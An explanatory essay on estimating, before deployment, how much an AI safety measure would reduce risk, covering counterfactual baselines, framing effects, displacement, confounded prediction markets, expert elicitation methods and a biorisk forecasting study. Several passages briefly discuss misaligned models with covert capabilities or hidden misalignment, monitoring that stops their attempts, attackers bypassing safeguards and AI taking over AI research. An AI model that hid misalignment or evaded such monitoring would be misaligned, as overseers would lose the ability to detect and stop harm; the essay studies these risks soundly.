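# Estimating How Much an AI Safety Measure Would Reduce Risk Before It Is Deployed

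## The quantity to be estimated

An AI safety measure is anything that a company, a government or a standards body puts in place to make harm from AI less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen, locks on the servers that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), legally required pre-release audits, and a decision to postpone a training run. Each takes money or time, and whoever decides on one has to judge how much harm it would prevent before it takes effect.

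The resources a safety measure requires are usually easier to estimate than the reduction in risk. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, until January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports a delay of at least six weeks and the reassignment of more than 100 technical employees who had been making models more capable. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning that it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

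The benefit is harder to quantify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. This figure doesn't measure how much the delay would raise the chance of a good outcome, and it excludes the security and alignment work for which Anthropic wanted the six weeks. Two people could therefore accept the figure and still disagree about whether the delay was worthwhile.

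Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people's actions can change the size of the risks from AI development, and he rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed. If so, it makes sense to ask how much any particular action would change the risks.

### Risk with and without the measure

Take a defined harm and a stated period, say the theft of one company's model weights within the next year. The baseline risk, R₀, is the probability of that harm over that period if the company does not adopt the measure. R₁ is the probability of the same harm if the company does adopt it and everyone else is free to respond: thieves look for another way in, employees find workarounds, rivals change their plans. The counterfactual risk reduction is the difference:

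ΔR = R₀ − R₁

Both terms are probabilities under an action, which can differ considerably from probabilities conditional on learning that someone took the action. R₀ includes the effect of whatever the company would have done without the measure, so it also differs from the risk with no safeguards. An effect is always relative to some alternative, as Holland (1986) insists in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, so the effect is poorly defined if the alternative is vague. ΔR can also be negative. For example, a measure could raise the risk if it slows a careful developer while a careless one catches up.

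The absolute reduction is ΔR in percentage points. The relative reduction is ΔR divided by R₀. If new locks would bring the risk of theft down from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the head of security can truthfully tell the board that they halve the risk. The finance director can reply, just as truthfully, that they raise the chance of a year without theft from 98 to 99 per cent. The same halving means very different things at different baselines:

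| Baseline risk | Risk with the measure | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Companies that must adopt it to prevent one theft, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 20 points | 5 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 50% | 0.005 points | 20,000 |

The way a risk reduction is expressed influences professionals. In the survey of general practitioners in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68 per cent said they would take a drug that halved their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death. Only 18 per cent of a second group said they would take it when told that it raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 per cent. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a review of 35 studies, found that people perceive relative reductions as larger than absolute ones and find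 them more persuasive, with no difference between health professionals and consumers. None of the 35 studies involved policy makers, so applying the result to people who decide on AI measures is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

One problem is that a relative figure leaves each reader to supply the baseline. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested this on a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50 per cent, others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When the first group guessed the higher risk, their median guess was 17 in 100, close to the actual figure, but the typical individual guess was off by 11 in 100. Most people have some sense of how common memory trouble is, but hardly anyone has a comparable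 sense of how often thieves steal model weights, so two people who hear that a measure "halves the risk" may have baselines in mind that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Absolute numbers alone do not solve the problem. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, most dentists misread the benefit of a treatment in either form because they ignored the baseline of 4 in 100 they had been given. An estimate should therefore state R₀, R₁ and the difference together.

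Absolute reductions are the ones to weigh against costs and side effects, but they often can't be carried over to groups with a different baseline risk. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that applying a reduction of 10 percentage points to a group whose risk is 7 per cent yields a probability of minus 3 per cent. Relative effects tend to be more consistent across settings, according to evidence cited in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*. A common procedure is therefore to take a relative reduction measured elsewhere and multiply it by the baseline risk of the case at hand, so the result depends on how accurate that baseline is.

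### Why nobody can observe the effect

Observing both R₀ and R₁ would require two copies of the same world, one with the measure and one without. The same difficulty arises with a single medical patient. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new operation. She gets the standard treatment, and nobody learns that the operation would have shortened her life by three years. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. No one can observe the same unit both treated and untreated, so no one can observe the effect on that unit. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes this limit as logical and not merely statistical, so more data about Joyce would not help.

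Even observing both the world with the measure and the world without it would show only whether the harm happened in each. If the thieves fail in both, the locks made no difference that year, but they may still have been a sensible purchase, just as a fire extinguisher is in a year without fires. ΔR is the measure's average effect over all the ways the year might go, given what the estimator knows beforehand.

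Holland describes two ways round the problem, both resting on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that the thing being studied would have stayed the same if left alone. A technician who knows from long use how an instrument normally reads can change one thing and attribute any difference to that change. People reason this way whenever they flick a light switch, and the inference fails if the light has been flickering by itself. The second is to treat randomly chosen members of a large population, leave the rest alone, and compare the averages. Suppose 20,000 similar companies draw lots and half of them fit the new locks. If the risk of theft is 2 per cent without the locks and 1 per cent with them, the companies without them would suffer about 200 thefts and the others about 100. That gap is nearly six times its standard error, so chance alone would almost never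 produce it.

The comparison needs units that do not affect one another. Vaccines are the standard counterexample, also used in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), because vaccinating one person helps protect the neighbours through herd immunity. Cars and patients are often close enough to independent, but companies targeted by the same attackers may not be. If thieves who encounter the new locks move on to companies without them, thefts at those companies rise, and the comparison overstates how much the locks reduce theft.

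For a rare global catastrophe, hardly any of this is available. There is only one world and no control group, conditions change too fast for last year to show what this year would be like without the measure, and the catastrophe itself could end the record. The remaining evidence is that the catastrophe has not happened yet, which is very weak evidence. Suppose the agreed baseline risk is 2 per cent a year, and an observer thinks it equally likely that a measure halves this risk or does nothing. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent if the measure works and 98 per cent if it does not. After one such year, the observer's confidence that the measure works should rise from 50 to about 50.3 per cent, and after ten in a row it should reach 52.5 per cent.

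When effects vary widely between units, Holland warns, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest. Locks that halve thefts across 10,000 ordinary companies may protect a developer much less if a foreign intelligence service wants its model weights. Direct observation is possible only for parts of the path to harm that happen repeatedly, such as attempts to trick a filter.

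### From a test result to a drop in risk

Test results often exist before deployment, but they show efficacy, which is how well a safety measure works in a test or trial. The relative reduction in risk depends on field effectiveness, which is how well the measure works in ordinary use, with errors, partial compliance and opponents who adapt. A smoke alarm may sound every time smoke reaches it on a laboratory bench, but in real homes the batteries run flat, and people take the alarm down after burnt toast sets it off. Medical trials record a version of this gap, since the effect of being assigned to a treatment can differ from the effect of sticking to it. Higgins and colleagues note that most Cochrane reviews aim to estimate the effect of assignment. The gap may well be wider for AI safety measures than for smoke alarms, because opponents can study a safety measure and look for ways around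 it.

Coverage is the share of the relevant systems, firms or users that the measure reaches. For smoke alarms, it is the share of homes that have one. A plain count can mislead. If the homes most likely to burn are also the least likely to have an alarm, alarms in 80 per cent of homes may cover only 50 per cent of fires.

Displacement is harm that a measure blocks on one route and that then happens by another. A householder fits a strong lock on the front door, and the burglar comes in by the window or robs the house next door. A similar effect could limit a proposed rule that AI companies wait 60 days before using a new AI system in their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds, using the AI Futures Project's model, that the rule would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, because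 research would continue with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Published assessments of AI safeguards raise all of these problems. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that sophisticated actors can get around current methods, that effectiveness varies with the setting, that developers often apply the methods inconsistently, and that there are few shared metrics for real-world performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

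For a rare harm, a rough formula ties the terms together:

relative reduction ≈ coverage × field effectiveness × (1 − share displaced)

A hypothetical filter blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests in testing but only 60 per cent in use. It runs on services that account for half of the risk, and 30 per cent of the harms it blocks happen by another route anyway. The relative reduction in risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. On a baseline risk of 2 per cent, that is an absolute reduction of 0.42 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the estimate used the test result alone. Even 0.42 could be too high, because skilled attackers probably send a disproportionate share of the requests that get through, and the formula treats those requests as no more dangerous than the ones the filter blocks.

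### Cost-effectiveness and the evidence for it

A measure is cost-effective if it averts a lot of expected harm per dollar compared with other uses of the same money. If the size of the harm is fixed, the expected harm averted is ΔR times that size. Suppose a theft of weights would do $10 billion of damage, and locks costing $20 million would reduce the risk of theft by one percentage point. The locks would avert $100 million of expected harm, or $5 for each dollar spent, so they are worth buying if there is no better use of the money. But if spending the same $20 million on vetting staff would avert $160 million of expected harm, or $8 per dollar, vetting is more cost-effective.

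The same figures give the break-even reduction, the risk reduction at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. Here it is $20 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.2 percentage points. People who could not say whether the true reduction is 0.5 points or 2 may still be confident that it exceeds 0.2, and that would be enough for a yes-or-no decision on the locks alone. A measure's downsides need as much care as its benefits, because some of the largest involve no spending. Anthropic's six weeks, for instance, also delayed whatever good the next model would do.

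Some safety measures make an attack less destructive without making it less likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the expected harm for each pathway as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it. An estimator can also calculate the product with and without a safety measure. Identity checks might reduce the number of attempts, a filter might reduce the share that succeed, and a stockpile of vaccines might reduce the harm per success. An estimator who looked only at the probability of an attack would miss the benefit of the stockpile. To include it, the estimator can build severity into the definition of the harm ("an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people") or compare expected harms directly.

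Evidence on ΔR comes from several sources. Experts can give their judgement, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 of them. Analysts can model the path to harm and put a probability on each step, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. Engineers can test the measure itself, for example by paying people to try to break it. Older fields, such as computer security, drug safety and industrial regulation, have records of what similar measures achieved once they were in force.

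## Stating the measure and what would happen without it

An estimator can combine expert judgements, models and test results only if they all concern the same R₀ and the same R₁, and often they don't. Someone who says that independent audits would make AI safer could mean a week of conversation with one company's finished chatbot, or months of inspection at every large developer, enforced by fines. The risk without the measure is equally unclear, since some developers might arrange audits voluntarily.

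### Writing a question that has an answer

The harm needs a threshold so that an outsider can tell afterwards whether it happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, at first counted any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. It raised the figure to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. If ordinary cybercrime passes the threshold every year, R₀ and R₁ are both close to 100 per cent, and no measure appears to reduce the risk.

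The same researchers chose a period of five years because they thought three would tie the experts too closely to current AI capabilities, and ten or more would add uncertainty without making the answers more useful. Even five years is hard to forecast, since Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over some months. The question should also include the date the measure takes effect. For example, if a law takes two years to come into force and then halves a small, evenly spread risk, the risk over five years falls by about 30 per cent.

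The next step is to state the measure. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) gives a usable starting description of an audit, in which an outside body judges a model's safety before release and has enough access to train the model further. That access matters because an auditor who can retrain a model may bring out abilities that a week of conversation would miss. An estimator would still want to know how long the audit lasts and whether a bad result can stop the release.

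A measure's effect also depends on who must comply and what happens to those who don't. Uuk and colleagues assumed that measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Answers based on that assumption are closer to estimates of efficacy than of effectiveness in the field. A question can describe the enforcement (the regulator's staff, the size of the fines) or leave the expert to predict it, but it has to make clear which.

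People most often leave out what would happen without the measure, even though the size of the effect depends on it. One of the 272 experts in the survey asked whether "harm" meant an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo".

Companies' safety practices usually change even if they don't adopt the proposed measure. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. Companies can also withdraw safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms, one of which is that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei defends this change as necessary for flexibility. A baseline that assumes today's practices will continue could therefore be too high or too low.

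With these parts filled in, the claim about audits might become:

> In each of the two cases below, what is the probability that, between January 2027 and December 2031, a single cyberattack that relied on an AI model causes more than $20 billion in direct losses, as judged by a named panel of insurers?
>
> (a) From January 2028, EU law requires every company that sells access to one of the 20 most capable models to give a licensed auditor 60 days of access before release, including the ability to retrain the model. The auditor can block the release. The regulator has 50 staff and can fine a company 3 per cent of its turnover.
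>
> (b) The bill fails. Companies, attackers and governments do whatever you expect them to do, which may include voluntary audits or a similar law later.

This is long, and experts will still disagree about how good the auditors would be, but they will understand the question the same way.

### The survey of 272 experts

A much vaguer question can still produce precise-looking numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. In September 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk within their expertise, from a list of 24. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts revised their answers in October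 and again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

They did this for two scenarios. In "Business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "Pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks, and the reductions calculated from those averages.

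| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

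"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The reported fall of 8 percentage points to 9 per cent for misalignment implies a baseline of about 17 per cent. The study rounds the probabilities with mitigations, so the relative reductions could be off by about three percentage points.

Across the 24 risks, the largest falls in percentage points tended to occur where the baseline was high. The researchers offer three explanations: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on reducing them may already be under way, or a high number may have more room to fall. The study's design can't separate the three. The relative reductions help a little in assessing the last one. A uniform cut of 45 per cent would also produce larger falls in points for larger risks, and most of the table roughly fits that pattern, but competitive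 dynamics fell by the largest share from the lowest baseline of the five. If work is already under way, it belongs in business as usual, so an expert who counted it only under pragmatic mitigations would have overstated what new efforts add.

The researchers admit that different experts may have imagined different policy packages. They kept the wording brief on purpose, because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose real-world meaning even experts wouldn't know. That worry is reasonable, but the brief wording makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose half the experts pictured strict licensing that would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities to 4 per cent, and the rest pictured voluntary guidelines that would leave it at 20. The average would be 12 per cent, as in the table, and would describe neither policy. The estimates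 fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks, but this shows only that experts consistently gave lower numbers when told to assume that people had made an effort.

The rows also can't be added together, because they can overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a measure that stopped it would appear twice.

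Uuk and colleagues name specific measures but don't estimate how much each would reduce risk. They gave 76 experts a list of 27 measures and asked how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed about audits by outsiders before release, and between 70 and 91 per cent about reporting incidents and sharing security information. These figures are shares of experts, so nine in ten could agree that a measure works while expecting it to remove only a fiftieth of the risk. The survey is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a government couldn't use it to judge whether the best measure on the list is worth $10 million or $10 billion. A forecasting study of biological risk has since asked experts for probabilities with and without named measures.

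### Learning that a law has passed, and passing it

Even a well-specified question can mislead an expert who treats the measure's adoption as evidence of how high the risk already was. Towns with flood walls may well flood more often than towns without them, because the towns that build walls are beside rivers. Learning that a town has a wall should therefore raise an estimate of its flood risk, but that doesn't mean building a wall causes floods.

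The same thing can happen with an AI law. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or fairly safe. The law would cut the risk of a given harm by 40 per cent in either case, but legislators are more likely to pass it if they see signs of danger.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Risk with the law | 6% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |

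If the law passes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the world is dangerous, so the risk is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 4.92 per cent. If the law fails, that chance is 20 per cent, and the risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 per cent. Comparing these conditional probabilities makes the law appear to raise the risk by about two percentage points.

The interventional probabilities apply when someone enacts or blocks the law regardless of the circumstances, so the two worlds remain equally likely. Without the law the risk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 per cent, and with it 3.3 per cent. The law therefore reduces the risk by 2.2 percentage points, or 40 per cent. A legislator deciding how to vote needs these interventional figures, while an insurer setting a premium after the vote needs the conditional ones.

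The error can also make a measure look more effective than it is, so an estimator can't assume that the bias is on the safe side. If cautious, well-run societies were more likely to pass such laws, so that the chance of passage was 20 per cent in the dangerous world and 80 per cent in the calm one, the conditional risks would be 1.68 per cent with the law and 8.2 per cent without it. The law would seem to cut the risk by 80 per cent when it really cuts it by 40 per cent.

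The Delphi survey may have some of this bias. An expert who is told that governments are making pragmatic efforts may picture unusually competent governments, or governments frightened into action by a disaster. The expert's estimate would then include the effect of the competence or the disaster as well as the effect of the efforts.

### Markets that bet on decisions

Some people would rather get such estimates from a market. In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event occurs, and its price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, the contract takes effect only if a stated condition is met. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, someone buys a contract for 12 cents and gets the money back if the condition isn't met. If it is met, the contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't.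 The economist Robin Hanson wants to use pairs of such markets to guide decisions, and calls government by this method futarchy. In his slides for *Conditional Markets*, one pair estimates the chance of war if the United States moves its troops and if it doesn't, and the decision-maker compares the two.

Dynomight objects that these prices are the wrong kind of probability, because they describe what happens when someone observes the condition, not when someone brings it about. Dynomight's earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the point with an invented presidential election in which a society that follows its markets chooses wrongly. In the example of the AI law, a contract on the harm would trade at about 5 cents if the law passes and 3 cents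 if it doesn't. A government that trusted these prices would reject a law that cuts the risk by 40 per cent.

Hanson acknowledges the problem in *Decision Selection Bias*, writing that decision-makers want to know the outcome each choice would cause, whereas the markets estimate outcomes conditional on each choice. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, he argues that the bias becomes rare under the right arrangements, for instance if the market itself makes the decision. The bias arises when the decision reveals something that the traders don't yet know. In the example, once traders know that the world is dangerous, the contracts trade at 6 cents with the law and 10 cents without, which is the right comparison.

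How well this defence works depends on the decision. If a company will decide on Friday whether to install a filter, and its own security staff can trade until Thursday night, traders may learn almost nothing new from the decision. The defence is weaker for a law, which can take years to pass. A serious accident during that time would make both the law and further harm more likely, and early prices would reflect that correlation. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects the defence more broadly, arguing that the good record of ordinary prediction markets doesn't carry over to markets used to make decisions, because an ordinary market has no influence on the event it predicts.

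Randomisation is a cleaner remedy. Hanson points out in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions don't have the bias. A government could commit to drawing lots in a small share of cases, and traders could bet on what would happen if a lottery imposed or blocked the law. Since a lottery is as likely to pick the law in a calm world as in a dangerous one, the prices would be 3.3 and 5.5 cents. But if the lottery is held one time in a hundred, traders get their money back the other 99 times and have little reason to do careful research, unless someone pays them more for it. A parliament also seems unlikely to leave a major AI law to chance. A company could more plausibly draw lots to decide which of its products gets a new filter first.

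Careful wording can have much the same effect as a real lottery. The question about audits could add that the vote was tied and a coin toss settled it, so that the law's passage is no evidence of danger. Another approach is to describe each world, ask for the risk with and without the law in each, and weight the answers by how likely each world is today. This works only if the descriptions include whatever affects both the danger and the decision. With either approach, the wording should hold fixed only what is true before the decision. A phrase like "all else being equal" can hold too much fixed, since it may lead experts to ignore attackers who change their methods in response to the law, and R₁ has to include those responses.

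### A measure that may come anyway

A legislator with the casting vote on a bill that will never return can compare 5.5 per cent with 3.3. A foundation that is considering paying for a campaign is in a different position, because the law might pass without its help. Suppose, generously, that the campaign would make passage certain. If the foundation does nothing, the chance of passage stays at 80 per cent in the dangerous world and 20 per cent in the calm one, and the risk is:

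0.5 × (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1) = 3.86 per cent

The campaign would bring this down to 3.3 per cent, a reduction of 0.56 points instead of 2.2.

A common shortcut is to multiply the full effect by the chance that the measure would not have happened otherwise. Here that chance is 50 per cent overall, so the shortcut gives 1.1 points, twice the correct figure. It overstates the effect because the law is most likely to pass anyway in the dangerous world, where it does the most good. This pattern seems likely for many AI safety measures, because companies and governments often act after an incident. An estimator should therefore judge how likely the measure is to be adopted anyway in each world, rather than apply a single discount at the end.

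Without a campaign for it, a measure may still be adopted, but later or in a weaker form. If a similar law would pass two years later without the campaign, the campaign's effect is two years of protection, plus any lasting difference between the two laws.

The same correction applies to the Delphi figures, because the business-as-usual scenario rules out new mitigations and so isn't a forecast. If pragmatic efforts had an even chance of happening anyway, regardless of how dangerous AI turned out to be, the expected risk from dangerous capabilities would be 16.75 per cent. Guaranteeing those efforts would reduce it by 4.75 points, half the reduction shown in the table.

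### When the risk is low for other reasons

The risk a company reports may be low for reasons other than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It supports this with separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe. A model may thus be safe because it can't do the harm, because it doesn't try, or because something stops it. Safeguards such as monitoring can be credited only with the harm they stop, and alignment training only with the attempts it prevents.

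Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

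How much a measure reduces risk depends on how high the risk would be without it, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is capable of catastrophic harm, a 10 per cent chance that a capable model attempts it, and a 50 per cent chance that monitoring stops the attempt. Monitoring then lowers the risk from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the chance that the model is capable were 50 per cent, the same monitoring would lower the risk from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, a reduction of 2.5 points. A company that credited monitoring with the whole difference between 5 per cent and the present 0.1 per cent would overstate the present reduction by a factor of about fifty.

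Limited capabilities also may not keep risk low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different threat, AI systems that take over AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An estimate of what a safeguard achieves should therefore name the models it covers and give the baseline risk for each generation. If a monitoring system takes two years to build, the relevant baseline is the risk from the models that will be running then, so a reduction of only 0.1 points today would be a poor reason to reject it.

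## Asking experts for probabilities with and without the measure

For many AI safety measures, the first figures for R₀ and R₁ must come from people's judgement, because the harm is too rare or too new for anyone to have counted it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which needs figures for reactor accidents that have never happened, lays out ten steps in its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). In the first six, the organisers define the task, form the panel, plan the work, send out the evidence, settle what the questions mean, and train the experts and pilot the questions. The experts give their numbers in the seventh.

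### From choosing the panel to the final answers

To answer a question about AI and bioterrorism, a panel needs experts on how hard it is to make a virus, how DNA suppliers check their orders, and how easily users get round a chatbot's filters, because hardly anyone knows all three. Many panels also include superforecasters, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, who know less about the subject but have more practice estimating probabilities.

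The choice of experts can shift the estimates, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to work on it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, about 42 per cent of the experts said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to limit this problem on a panel of eleven. He picked six experts whose published work showed different viewpoints, and five superforecasters recommended by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group, without knowing the superforecasters' views.

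In training, panel members learn what a 5th percentile is, practise on questions with known answers, and hear about common errors such as anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears). The time this takes varies widely. Egan, Menkov and Kantor used videos of three to four minutes in *Eliciting Uncertain Resilience Information for Risk Mitigation* (2022), but noted that nuclear safety studies may require days of an expert's time. Righetti advised his panel to spend about five hours.

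Pilots are worth running because experts misread questions. In one question, Righetti asked for the chance that a known virus would cause an epidemic if someone released it. Some people put it above 95 per cent and cited COVID-19, although a strain that caused a past pandemic wouldn't necessarily cause another today. Others seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Righetti gave the answers little weight.

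The experts then make their first estimates in private, so that a confident or senior colleague can't pull the others' estimates towards their own. An organiser can have the same effect. Righetti's panel read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates before giving theirs, which he describes as a trade-off between informing people and anchoring them. He had estimated that two new AI capabilities would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. The panel's median estimates were 0.1 per cent without the capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them. The agreement would be better evidence if the panel had not seen his numbers first.

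Next, the organiser circulates everyone's estimates and reasons, usually without names. The reasons give colleagues something to evaluate beyond a bare number, and may include facts they didn't know. For example, several of Righetti's reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism, while two argued the opposite. Sharing reasons can be dangerous, however. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of catastrophic pathogen risk without written explanations, because they feared that the explanations would help someone cause the harm. Without shared reasons, a panel loses most of the benefit of a second round.

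In the second round, each expert may revise their estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, after learning the result of a relevant laboratory trial and seeing each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers became much narrower. Because the forecasters received the trial result and the other forecasts together, nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out. Only narrowing that came from evidence would justify more confidence in the median.

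### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Procedures differ mainly in how the experts talk to each other and who produces the final number. In a classic Delphi, like the survey of 272 experts, they never meet, and the organiser computes a median or mean from their final anonymous answers. This is cheap, works for hundreds of people in different time zones, and hides which answers came from famous experts. But two experts can go through three rounds without noticing that they mean different things by "independent audit".

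IDEA (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the anonymous results, in which the experts compare evidence and clarify the question but don't try to agree. They answer again in private, and the organiser averages the second answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar process with nine cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They called it a modified Delphi, and it had two rounds of estimates with a facilitated discussion of the contentious points in between.

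In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a small group of experts agrees on one probability distribution. The experts first write down their own judgements, and a facilitator plots these side by side. The group then discusses them and agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. The decision-maker gets a single distribution and a record of the argument behind it. The method takes a skilled facilitator and a lot of time per question, and a forceful member can sway the group.

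For most AI safety measures, IDEA seems the best starting point. The panels are small enough for discussion, which can resolve disagreement about what the measure would involve in practice, and much of the disagreement is likely to be of this kind. Delphi makes more sense for a long list of measures or a very large panel, and SHELF for the two or three quantities that most affect a decision. Pressing for consensus is risky with any of these methods, because the group may agree on a distribution too narrow to reflect the range of expert views. The NRC's stated aim is to represent "the center, body, and range" of the technical community's views.

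### The 2025 biorisk study

The best example so far of asking experts about named AI safeguards is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) reached certain capabilities, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

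The 46 experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* came from top molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and more than three-quarters had a doctorate. The panel is well qualified to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but less clearly qualified to judge whether an AI company can stop people from tricking its models.

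One scenario supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The experts' median forecasts were:

| Situation in 2028 | Median annual probability | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast, with no special assumption about AI | 0.3% | about 1 in 330 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

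The safeguards would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since such an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, this would avert at least 850 expected deaths per year. The reduction is 68 per cent of the total risk in the scenario (0.85 divided by 1.25). It is 89 per cent of the risk that the AI capability adds, which is 0.95 points (1.25 minus 0.3).

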